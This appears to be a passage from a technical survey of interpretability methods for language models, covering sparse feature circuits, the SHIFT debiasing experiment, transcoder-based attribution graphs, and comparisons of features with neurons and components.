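Human ratings gave more direct evidence that features are easier to understand than neurons. Raters with a background in machine learning read the texts that activated each unit and scored its interpretability from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 33 and random features 53. The 30 features with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause averaged 62, while the corresponding neurons averaged 30. The raters came from a chat group for people interested in AI alignment, and they often described features by topic ("text about politics") when the grammar mattered instead. Less practised raters would probably have disagreed more.

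### Agreement across a relative clause

Marks and colleagues' most detailed example is the circuit for sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next word should be "have", not "has". They raised the node threshold until the graph was small enough to label by hand, which left 69 feature nodes and 17 error nodes, 86 in total.

The labelled graph in Marks and colleagues' conference talk has nodes at only three positions. Most of them, 48 features and 8 errors, are at the subject, "girls". Some of these features respond to particular words, like "women" or "mothers", and others to plural nouns in general. Another 5 features and 4 errors are at "that", including one feature active on relative pronouns and another active on both relative pronouns and prepositions. The remaining 16 features and 5 errors are at "hate", just before the verb the model has to predict. Several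 of these features promote plural verb forms, several promote singular ones, and others mark the end of a plural noun phrase.

Marks and colleagues interpret the graph as containing two pathways. In one, features detect the subject's number and then promote the matching verb forms in general. The other begins the same way, but features that detect the clause's boundaries help move the subject's number to the clause's last word, where it is needed to predict the verb. The circuit for prepositional phrases shares more than 85 percent of its features with this one, so the model seems to treat "that the assistants hate" and "near the cars" as similar interruptions. The overlap with the two easier sentence types is smaller.

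This is a plausible account of how a model could handle the sentence, and it fits what a linguist might expect. But the 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that the model kept about a fifth of its performance on the task when the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit. Fewer than 100 nodes account for most of the behaviour on average across the four sentence types, but this type evidently needs a larger circuit. The other four fifths of the performance might come from more features of the same kinds with weaker effects, in which case the two pathways would still be a good summary. It might also come from something else, and we cannot tell which from a graph of this size.

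The results for Gemma-2-2B were similar and had the same limitation. Its labelled circuit has 223 nodes and again a faithfulness of 0.21. It contains both pathways, plus features, absent from the Pythia circuit, that track whether the noun at the head of a phrase is singular or plural. These features stay active until the phrase ends, skipping over singular nouns inside a plural phrase. At each position they promote the matching verb form, most strongly on the phrase's last word.

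Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) later adapted the method to Gemma-1 2B, which has 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, to study how the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. They describe this work in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) argues that methods based on interventions require too much computation to be practical with large dictionaries, and instead estimates the connections between features by sparse regression.

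### SHIFT: editing a classifier through its features

If the labels on a circuit are right, a person should be able to use them to change what the model does. Marks and colleagues tested this with SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a technique meant for classifiers that have learned to rely on the wrong signal.

The researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender alone was enough to classify every example correctly. The classifier's input was Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over all the words of a biography. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, it identified the profession correctly 61.9 percent of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent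 of the time, so it had mostly learned to classify by gender.

SHIFT then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the circuit behind the classifier's answers on the training set, using the variant that sets activations to zero.
2. Look at each feature in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data, using the edited model's activations.

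The circuit had 67 features. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including one that activates on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that responds to "RN" and "nurse". They chose the features without using any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced test set. The "worst group" is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession on which the classifier has the lowest accuracy. For gender, 50 is ideal because the classifier's answers then carry no information about gender.

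| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Best neurons removed | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
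| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data from the start. Ablating the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the choice of features mattered. People could not do the same with neurons, because hardly any were interpretable. The researchers instead used the balanced labels to pick the neurons most responsible for the gender signal. This gave the neuron-based method an unfair advantage, but it still did worse than SHIFT.

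The Gemma result depends much more on retraining. The researchers removed 43 of the 46 features in its circuit, which made the classifier worse at predicting profession as well as gender. A simpler method, which needs no dictionary, classifies biographies only by their similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". It reached 90.2 percent on profession for Gemma, compared with 76.0 for SHIFT before retraining. For this model, Marks and colleagues also used the balanced data to pick the layer where the original classifier was most biased, to leave the most room for improvement.

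### Replications and a simpler explanation

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, repeated SHIFT on Pythia-70M with SAEs they had trained further on text similar to the biographies. Before they retrained the classifier, worst-group accuracy was 88.5 percent, compared with 76.0 percent with the ordinary SAEs. Part of the gain may come from how they chose the features. They ranked them using the balanced labels, while their figures for ordinary SAEs are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, who relied on human judgement. The results also depend heavily on the dictionary. When they kept only an eighth of the ordinary SAEs' features, worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6 percent, and retraining the classifier raised it only to 57.1 percent.

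*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), by a team that includes two of the original researchers, replaced the human judge with a language model. The team also simplified the search. Because their classifier reads the SAE's output directly, they could score a feature by multiplying how well its direction lines up with the classifier's weights by the difference in its average activation between the two classes. A single SAE of a newer type, which keeps only the k most active features, reached 90 percent on profession in Pythia-70M, compared with 88 percent in the team's tests of the original arrangement, which has SAEs throughout the model.

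SHIFT works without tracing a circuit through the layers. Even its original form uses only the list of nodes, because a person judges each feature separately and doesn't use the edges to decide which to remove. Its success is evidence that the features were well chosen and the labels were roughly right, but it doesn't test whether the edges correctly describe how one feature leads to another.

Karvonen and colleagues' results also raise doubt about whether the task requires more than removing gender-related words. Removing features from the token embeddings alone gave 86 percent accuracy, nearly as much as removing them from the whole model. At that point the model has not yet processed the text, so an embedding feature can respond only to which word is present. Marks and colleagues note that many nodes in their circuit simply detect gendered pronouns or names. *SHIFT relies on token-level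 features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a classifier trained on the biased data with the gender-related words deleted, using a different model's embeddings. It reached 92.7 percent on the balanced set, compared with 89 percent for a classifier trained on unbiased data.

Deleting words takes much less work than training SAEs, and on this dataset it works as well. But it requires someone to know beforehand that gender is the problem, whereas a person inspecting features might discover a shortcut that nobody had suspected. The experiment didn't test that advantage, because the researchers had built the gender bias into the data. Removing only the features in layers 0 to 4 gave 84 percent, so features beyond the embeddings carry some of the effect. A harder test would use an unwanted signal that depends on the meaning of whole sentences, so that deleting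 a list of words couldn't remove it.

For Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that their classifiers mostly picked up profession, even though the training data allowed either signal, so they had to reverse the task and remove profession to improve gender classification. Marks and colleagues had found a strongly gender-based classifier at a different layer of the same model. A classifier's initial bias therefore depends on the layer and on training settings such as batch size, so gains are hard to compare across studies.

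The technique has lasted mainly as a way of scoring SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with ideal training − original accuracy)

For the first Pythia result, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, calls the score Spurious Correlation Removal and applies it to product reviews as well as biographies. It picks the features automatically, using a second classifier trained to predict the unwanted signal. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses the score to evaluate SAEs on models with some of their weights removed.

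Work on larger models has moved from classifiers to generated text. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that ablating selected SAE features in Gemma-2-9B reduced stereotyped links between demographic groups and professions, while the model could still recognise which group a name suggested. On questions about education, similar ablations sometimes increased the bias.

### Circuits for thousands of behaviours

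In all these experiments, a person first chose which behaviour to explain. Marks and colleagues also tried to automate that choice, so that a pipeline starting from raw text could produce circuits for behaviours nobody had thought to look for.

They first collected places in The Pile, a large public text corpus, where Pythia-70M predicted the next token correctly and with high confidence. In the stricter version, the model had to give the token a probability above about 90 percent. They left out cases where the same two tokens had appeared together earlier in the text, since copying would otherwise have dominated the sample. For each remaining case, they built a vector describing the model's internal state. They tried several kinds, including feature activations, the features' estimated effects on the prediction, and the gradient with respect to the model's weights, an approach Eric Michaud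 and others had introduced in 2023. A clustering algorithm grouped cases with similar vectors, on the assumption that the model handles them similarly. They then computed a circuit for each cluster with the single-prompt variant, using the negative log-probability of the correct token as m.

This produced thousands of circuits, and the few examined closely contained some surprises. The circuit for one cluster, sequences that count upwards such as "Step 1, Step 2, Step 3, Step", combines two kinds of feature. Some increment numbers and letters in general. Others detect a narrow pattern, in which a word A was followed earlier by a particular number, such as 3, and copy that number. Together, they lead the model to predict 4 after "A3 … A".

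Another cluster contains places where the next word is "to" before a verb. Its circuit has two largely separate mechanisms. One responds to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". The other responds to an object between a verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". The cluster looked like a single behaviour from the text alone, and the two mechanisms became visible only in the circuit.

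Nobody has checked most of these circuits. Marks and colleagues put them online without labels and say that how to evaluate them is an open problem. The pipeline produces graphs much faster than people can read them. Because the effects are summed over positions, the graphs also don't show which words the features acted on. A cluster can mix several mechanisms, as the one for "to" does, so its averaged circuit may not match what the model does on any single sentence.

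## Building an attribution graph from transcoder features

In the SAE circuits of Marks and colleagues, the weight of an edge between two features is only an estimate, because the model's MLP blocks lie between the features and respond nonlinearly. To avoid this problem, researchers building an attribution graph first replace the MLP blocks with transcoders. They can then compute the direct effect of one feature on another exactly, as a product. However, the graph describes the modified model, which may not work in the same way as the original.

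### Replacing what an MLP block computes

An SAE trained on an MLP block's output decomposes that output into a sum of features, but the block's neurons still compute it. To find out how a feature before the block affects a feature after it, a researcher has to follow the signal through thousands of nonlinear neurons. A gradient summarizes their combined effect as one slope, but that slope changes from prompt to prompt.

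Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use a feature for Polish surnames to illustrate the limits of patching on a single prompt. If patching shows that this feature activates another one after the MLP block, we still don't know whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the later feature stays inactive on some prompts where the Polish surname feature is active.

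A transcoder replaces the block's whole computation. It takes the block's input x and computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

TC(x) = Dz + b′

where z holds the feature activations and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ (a row of E), which determines how strongly the feature responds to x. It also has a decoder vector dᵢ (a column of D), which the transcoder adds to its output in proportion to the feature's activation. Training minimises

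‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the error in imitating the block, and the second keeps most features at zero.

Now take a feature i in an early layer and a feature j in a later one, at the same token position. Feature j reads the residual stream, to which feature i has added zᵢdᵢ. The contribution of i to the input of j is therefore

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

In feature i's contribution to feature j, zᵢ(dᵢ · eⱼ), only the activation zᵢ depends on the prompt. The product dᵢ · eⱼ is fixed once training ends. If that product is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5 when zᵢ is 3 and 0.5 when zᵢ is 1. The contributions to feature j add up to its pre-activation, and feature j still applies a ReLU to that sum.

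A feature at one position can affect a feature at another only through attention heads. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention weights from the actual run as constants, which makes each head linear, so the contributions still add up. They then trace a circuit backwards from one feature, keeping only the largest contributions at each step.

Transcoder features seem to be about as easy to understand as SAE features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

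### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues built on this method in 2025 but changed the dictionary. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information written early fades unless later layers write it again. With a separate transcoder for each layer, every repetition gets its own feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contained a path of length seven made up of only Copenhagen features.

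A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent the whole chain with one feature. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If xₗ is the residual stream that the features of layer l read, their activations are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT's approximation of the MLP output yₗ then combines the features of all layers up to l:

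ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

Here Dₖₗ is the matrix of decoder vectors with which the features of layer k write to layer l. The loss again has two parts:

reconstruction = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖²

sparsity = λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₗᵢ‖ · aₗᵢ)

In the second, aₗᵢ is the activation of feature i in layer l, and ‖dₗᵢ‖ is the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active features.

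Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for an 18-layer research model. The largest CLT for the research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. A CLT for Haiku with 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token, has an error of 21.7 percent.

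In the Copenhagen example, the CLT collapsed the chain into features in layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. But the graph from per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other in turn, an interaction that the CLT's graph doesn't show. If the original model does work this way, the CLT's graph is wrong on that point.

### The local replacement model

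Ameisen and colleagues replace each layer's MLP output with ŷₗ and call the result the replacement model. Its attention heads work as usual, but on the altered residual stream. With the largest CLT, its most likely next token matched the 18-layer model's on 50 percent of prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Even so, a 50 percent match is too low for studying a particular answer. Errors build up because an error in one layer changes the input to the next.

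For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. They then make three changes to the replacement model:

- At each layer and token position, they add the error yₗ − ŷₗ as a constant.
- They fix all attention weights at their recorded values.
- They do the same for the denominators by which the normalisation layers divide the residual stream.

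Every activation and logit in the local replacement model now matches the original model exactly. The errors were chosen to produce this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work alike. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. Here that point is the unaltered prompt, so researchers have to test hypotheses drawn from a graph by intervening on the original model.

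### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node:

- **Token nodes** hold the embeddings of the prompt's tokens.
- **Feature nodes** each stand for one active feature at one position.
- **Error nodes** hold the constant errors, one for each layer and position. Nothing in the graph explains them, so they have no incoming edges.
- **Output nodes** are the logits of the most likely next tokens.

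An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source feature and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two. The virtual weight adds up every linear route by which the source's decoder vectors can reach the target's encoder vector, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. For a token or error node, the node's own vector takes the place of the activation and decoder.

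Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4, and one attention head carries its output to a later position, where it feeds into a second feature. The head gives "Digital" an attention weight of 0.5. Multiplying the first feature's decoder vector, the head's matrices and the second feature's encoder vector gives 0.3. The edge between the two features has a weight of 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If other heads also connect the two features, their contributions are added to the edge's weight.

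A feature's pre-activation h is exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

hₜ = Σₛ A(s→t)

A researcher can account for all the input to any feature, although some of it may come from error nodes. One backward pass through the original model gives all the edges into one target if the researcher blocks the gradient at the MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation denominators. The number of passes grows with the number of active features, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

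### Direct effects and total effects

Unlike these edges, the scores in an SAE circuit measure total effects. Marks and colleagues score a feature by its indirect effect on m in the original model, which includes every route to the output, even those through changes in where the attention heads attend.

An edge in an attribution graph is one feature's direct effect on the next. Computing it requires no contrasting prompt, so the graph can include features that a pair of prompts would share. For this reason, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, consider the edges of transcoder circuits more accurate than those of SAE circuits. But the edges are exact only for the rewritten model, and they leave out any effect a feature has by changing attention weights. A large edge may also matter little to the answer, because the feature it points to may have almost no effect on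 the output.

### Influence on the output

To find out which nodes matter, Ameisen and colleagues combine the edges into paths. They replace every edge weight with its absolute value and divide by the total going into the target, so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. In the resulting matrix A, the entry in row t and column s is the share of t's input that comes from s. Multiplying A by itself gives the shares that arrive by two-step paths, and so on, so the total influence over paths of every length is

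B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

A graph with one token, two features and one output logit shows how this works. The logit draws 0.6 of its input from feature f₁, 0.3 from f₂ and 0.1 from an error node. Feature f₁ draws 0.9 of its input from the token and f₂ draws 0.5, and the rest is error in both cases. The token's influence on the logit is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.69

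The other 0.31 starts at error nodes: 0.1 reaches the logit directly, 0.06 through f₁ and 0.15 through f₂.

The token's share is the graph's replacement score, the fraction of influence on the output that travels from the prompt entirely through features. The graph completeness score is more lenient. For each node, it takes the share of input that doesn't come from errors, and then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output. If the logit itself has a weight of 1, the score here is

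(1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 1.59 / 1.9 ≈ 0.84

Completeness looks one step back from each node, whereas an error anywhere along a path counts against the replacement score.

Influence is computed from absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish support from suppression. A feature that lowers the logit by 2 counts as much as one that raises it by 2, and two opposing paths add up when their effects would cancel. Influence is useful for deciding which parts of the graph to read, but understanding what those parts do requires the signed edges.

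### Pruning

The pruning algorithm first ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones, up to a set share of the total influence (80 percent by default). It then scores each remaining edge by its normalised weight times the influence of its target, and keeps the edges that make up 98 percent of the total score.

In the small graph, the influences of the token, f₁, f₂ and the errors are 0.69, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.31, which add up to 1.9. The token and f₁ account for 68 percent of this total. Adding f₂ would bring the share to 84 percent, so the default setting removes f₂. Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors when scoring a pruned graph, so the replacement score falls from 0.69 to 0.54.

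They report how the choice of threshold affects the graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the 18-layer model completes with "SG":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning at the default threshold typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose this threshold by hand to get graphs a person could read. Graphs for longer prompts often still have hundreds of nodes after pruning.

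### How much the features capture

The advantage of CLTs is clearest in the replacement score. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph from a CLT with 10 million features scored 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.37, although the two graphs had similar completeness scores (0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders).

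Path length probably explains most of this gap. On the Copenhagen prompt, paths from a token to the output averaged 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If 80 percent of the input at each step comes from features, about 60 percent of the influence remains after 2.3 steps. At 78 percent per step, about 40 percent remains after 3.7 steps. This is only a rough check because it combines figures from two prompts, but the results are close to the actual scores.

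Other groups have confirmed the advantage on open models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by researchers from five organisations, describes experiments on GPT-2 by Stepan Shabalin and colleagues. CLTs generally beat per-layer transcoders even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. The experiments also showed that matching the original model's output more closely doesn't necessarily give a more complete graph. When the researchers trained a set of per-layer transcoders further to improve this match, the KL divergence between the replacement model's output and the original's fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

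JumpReLU controls how many features each layer uses only indirectly, through the sparsity penalty. In the most recent improvement, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the 360 highest-ranked for each token of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. During training, the CLT came to use about 14 features in layer 16, where MLP outputs are hardest to reconstruct, and fewer than one on average in the last layer.

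Over 100 prompts, the average replacement score was 0.617 and the average completeness 0.902, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 when every layer had to use exactly ten features. The CLT left 27 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. A JumpReLU version left 32 percent unexplained but had the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute that ranking to its 452 active features per token, which give the graph more routes that avoid error nodes. Comparing replacement scores is therefore fair only between dictionaries with similar numbers of active features.

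### An acronym, step by step

Ameisen and colleagues explain their method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym.

The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group":

1. Each word activates features for that word. On "Digital", for example, three features respond to the word in different contexts and in upper or lower case.
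2. Attention heads carry this information to the end of the prompt. There it activates features that promote a letter in a particular place, such as "say D_" for a D at the start or "say _A" for an A after the first letter.
3. Some of these feed features for combinations of letters, such as "say DA_", which depends on both "Digital" and "Analytics".
4. The paths meet in "say DAG" features, which raise the logit of "DAG".

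The model also needs to recognize that it should produce an acronym and account for the N already there. The graph contains features for both, with positive edges to the output. Each group of features also has a direct edge to the output that passes only through attention heads.

Each name in this account refers to a group of features, called a supernode. "Say D_" contains six features and "say _A" only one. For this prompt, the three "digital" features matter only because the word starts with D, and all three have positive edges to the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit. They group features by hand because they found no automatic method that worked in every case.

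The word "National" has hardly any influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph treats as fixed. The graph shows that information about "Digital" reached the end of the prompt and what effect it had there, but not how the heads selected the right words.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph explains one output. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen liken it to an execution trace, the record of a single run of a program: it can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Transcoders seem to offer a way to the general algorithm, because the connection between two features along the residual stream doesn't depend on the prompt. For CLT features s and t, this global weight is

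V(s,t) = (sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers before t) · eₜ

Dunefsky and colleagues apply the same idea to words by multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. This shows which tokens the feature responds to without running any text through the model. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of Eastern European surnames.

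Interference between features makes global weights much harder to interpret. Because feature vectors overlap, nearly every pair of features has some connection. Two features can have a large weight between them even if they never occur in the same text, in which case the weight has no effect on what the model does. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest global weights of a "say a game name" feature, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. Interference causes less trouble in a single-prompt graph, because inactive features contribute nothing.

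One remedy is to take into account how often the features are active together. Target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, multiplies the global weight by such a statistic:

TWERA(s,t) = V(s,t) · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

where E is the average over a large body of text. Sorted in this way, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. But the statistic can push a tiny weight to the top of the list. It also misses suppression: if one feature reliably keeps another from activating, the two are never active together, and their TWERA is zero however strong the connection. Another remedy is to look only at features that are active on a narrow task. For two-digit addition, this gave a network of connections that were mostly interpretable.

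Until recently, the claim that large weights could be useless rested mostly on such indirect evidence. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, demonstrated it in a trained one-layer transformer. When the current token is "IN", the largest weight along the direct path to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The weight presumably survives training because other parts of the model nearly always outweigh its effect.

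Turner and colleagues then rewrote the whole model as weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which expanded its 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million weights. Removing the 70 percent with the smallest effect on the output raised prediction loss by only 0.01 nats, but it still left roughly 100 million weights for a one-layer model. Almost half the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so better filtering would probably not shrink the network much further. They conclude that a sparse global description will need a better set of units.

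### Open tools and what they cost

As part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Hanna and Piotrowski wrote *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds, prunes and displays attribution graphs. A user supplies a prompt and a model with ready-made transcoders. By default, the library traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95 percent of the probability. It can also trace back from the difference between two logits. The user can then label features in a browser, group them into supernodes, and change their activations in the original model to see the effects.

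In 2026, PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, on the public index of Python packages, lists transcoders for these models:

| Model | Parameters | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | per-layer |
| Gemma-3 | 270 million to 27 billion | per-layer |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | cross-layer |

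Making a graph takes little compute once the transcoders are trained. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. Google Colab offers free use of a GPU that meets the 15-gigabyte minimum. The library keeps most of the transcoder weights on disk, since they often take up far more space than the model. It also limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes by default, because the number of active features grows with the length of the prompt.

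Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, lets people generate attribution graphs without writing code. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint report in 2025. In 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs that also trace attention, using a method from the OpenMOSS group.

Training the dictionary takes the most computing resources. A CLT needs decoder vectors from every layer to every later layer, so their number grows with the square of the model's depth. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide an open library that trains the CLT and passes it to *circuit-tracer* to make the graphs. They trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs and report a replacement score of about 0.8. They compressed the activations used for training from about 20 terabytes to 4.

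The table compares this run with two estimates by Ameisen and colleagues for Gemma-2 and with the CLT for Qwen3-8B. The last figure is derived from the time per training step on 128 GPUs that Zhuo and colleagues give.

| Model | CLT features | Training tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 million | 0.3 billion | 136 |
| Gemma-2-2B (estimate) | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma-2-9B (estimate) | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |
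| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 million | 3.2 billion | about 4,900 |

A university group has enough compute for the first two, but the other two need a large cluster or weeks on a small one. Zhuo and colleagues say the cost of each run kept them from training anything larger, and they published their weights so that others don't have to repeat the work. Per-layer transcoders remain the usual choice for larger open models because they need far fewer parameters and researchers can train them one layer at a time.

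## Choosing the units: features, neurons or whole components

A dictionary of learned features takes a lot of computation to train and always leaves part of the model's activity unexplained. Attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons are already part of the model, so they have neither problem. Learned features are therefore worth using only if they give smaller circuits or clearer labels than these components do. Until about 2025, most researchers assumed they did. Several recent studies have tested this assumption, and the results favour neurons more than many people expected.

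### Heads and MLP blocks

Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, few enough that a researcher can patch each one and measure its effect exactly instead of estimating it with gradients. Heads are also the natural units for studying how a model finds the right earlier word, as in the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

Li and Subramani tested how much a circuit of heads and blocks reveals about a particular task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including two-digit addition, IOI, true-or-false logic and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored all components with EAP-IG and kept the top 10 percent. A task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these single-prompt circuits. They then computed two scores:

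reuse = average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost after ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost after ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits

The median reuse was 88.6 percent, so the same components recurred from prompt to prompt. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own, with a specificity gap of only 0.7 percentage points.

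The counts for Gemma-2-2B suggest why. The top 10 percent of its components is 24 components, and on addition prompts an average of 23.7 of them were MLP blocks. A circuit like this is little more than a list of the model's MLP blocks, which nearly every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

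Li and Subramani cite a study of GPT-2 Medium in which the IOI circuit shared 78 percent of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The shared parts may simply be ones that the model needs for almost everything, though researchers have taken such overlaps as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm.

Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani ablated the components that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit, the model lost 95 percent of its accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

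Surprisingly, switching the scoring method changed a circuit more than switching the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, meaning that 23 percent of the components found by either method were found by both. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. EAP-IG and RelP scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The specificity gap was larger under RelP but still small, at 5.4 points.

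### Neurons before the down-projection

Arora and colleagues attribute much of the poor result for neurons in Marks and colleagues' comparison to what had counted as a neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, as in most current models, an MLP block computes

h = SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x)

mlp(x) = W₃h

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron, and it can be positive or negative. The matrix W₃, called the down-projection, then mixes all the neurons together to give the block's output. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of that output as their "neurons".

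Suppose a single neuron is responsible for a behaviour. The circuit needs only one node if its nodes are entries of h, but many if they are entries of mlp(x), because the neuron writes to the residual stream along a direction that usually has some component in all 4,096 dimensions. The nonlinearity acts on each entry of h separately, which gives those entries individual roles, but nothing in the architecture does the same for the entries of mlp(x).

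Arora and colleagues compared the units on the same four types of subject-verb agreement sentence that Marks and colleagues had used. For each type, they found circuits in Llama 3.1 8B from 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on 40 others. They ranked the nodes by score, kept the top ones and mean-ablated the rest. When they scored the nodes with integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features.

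With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the remaining gap with SAE circuits. The SAE circuits could also include error nodes that scored highly enough. The neuron circuits needed no error nodes because neurons have no reconstruction error.

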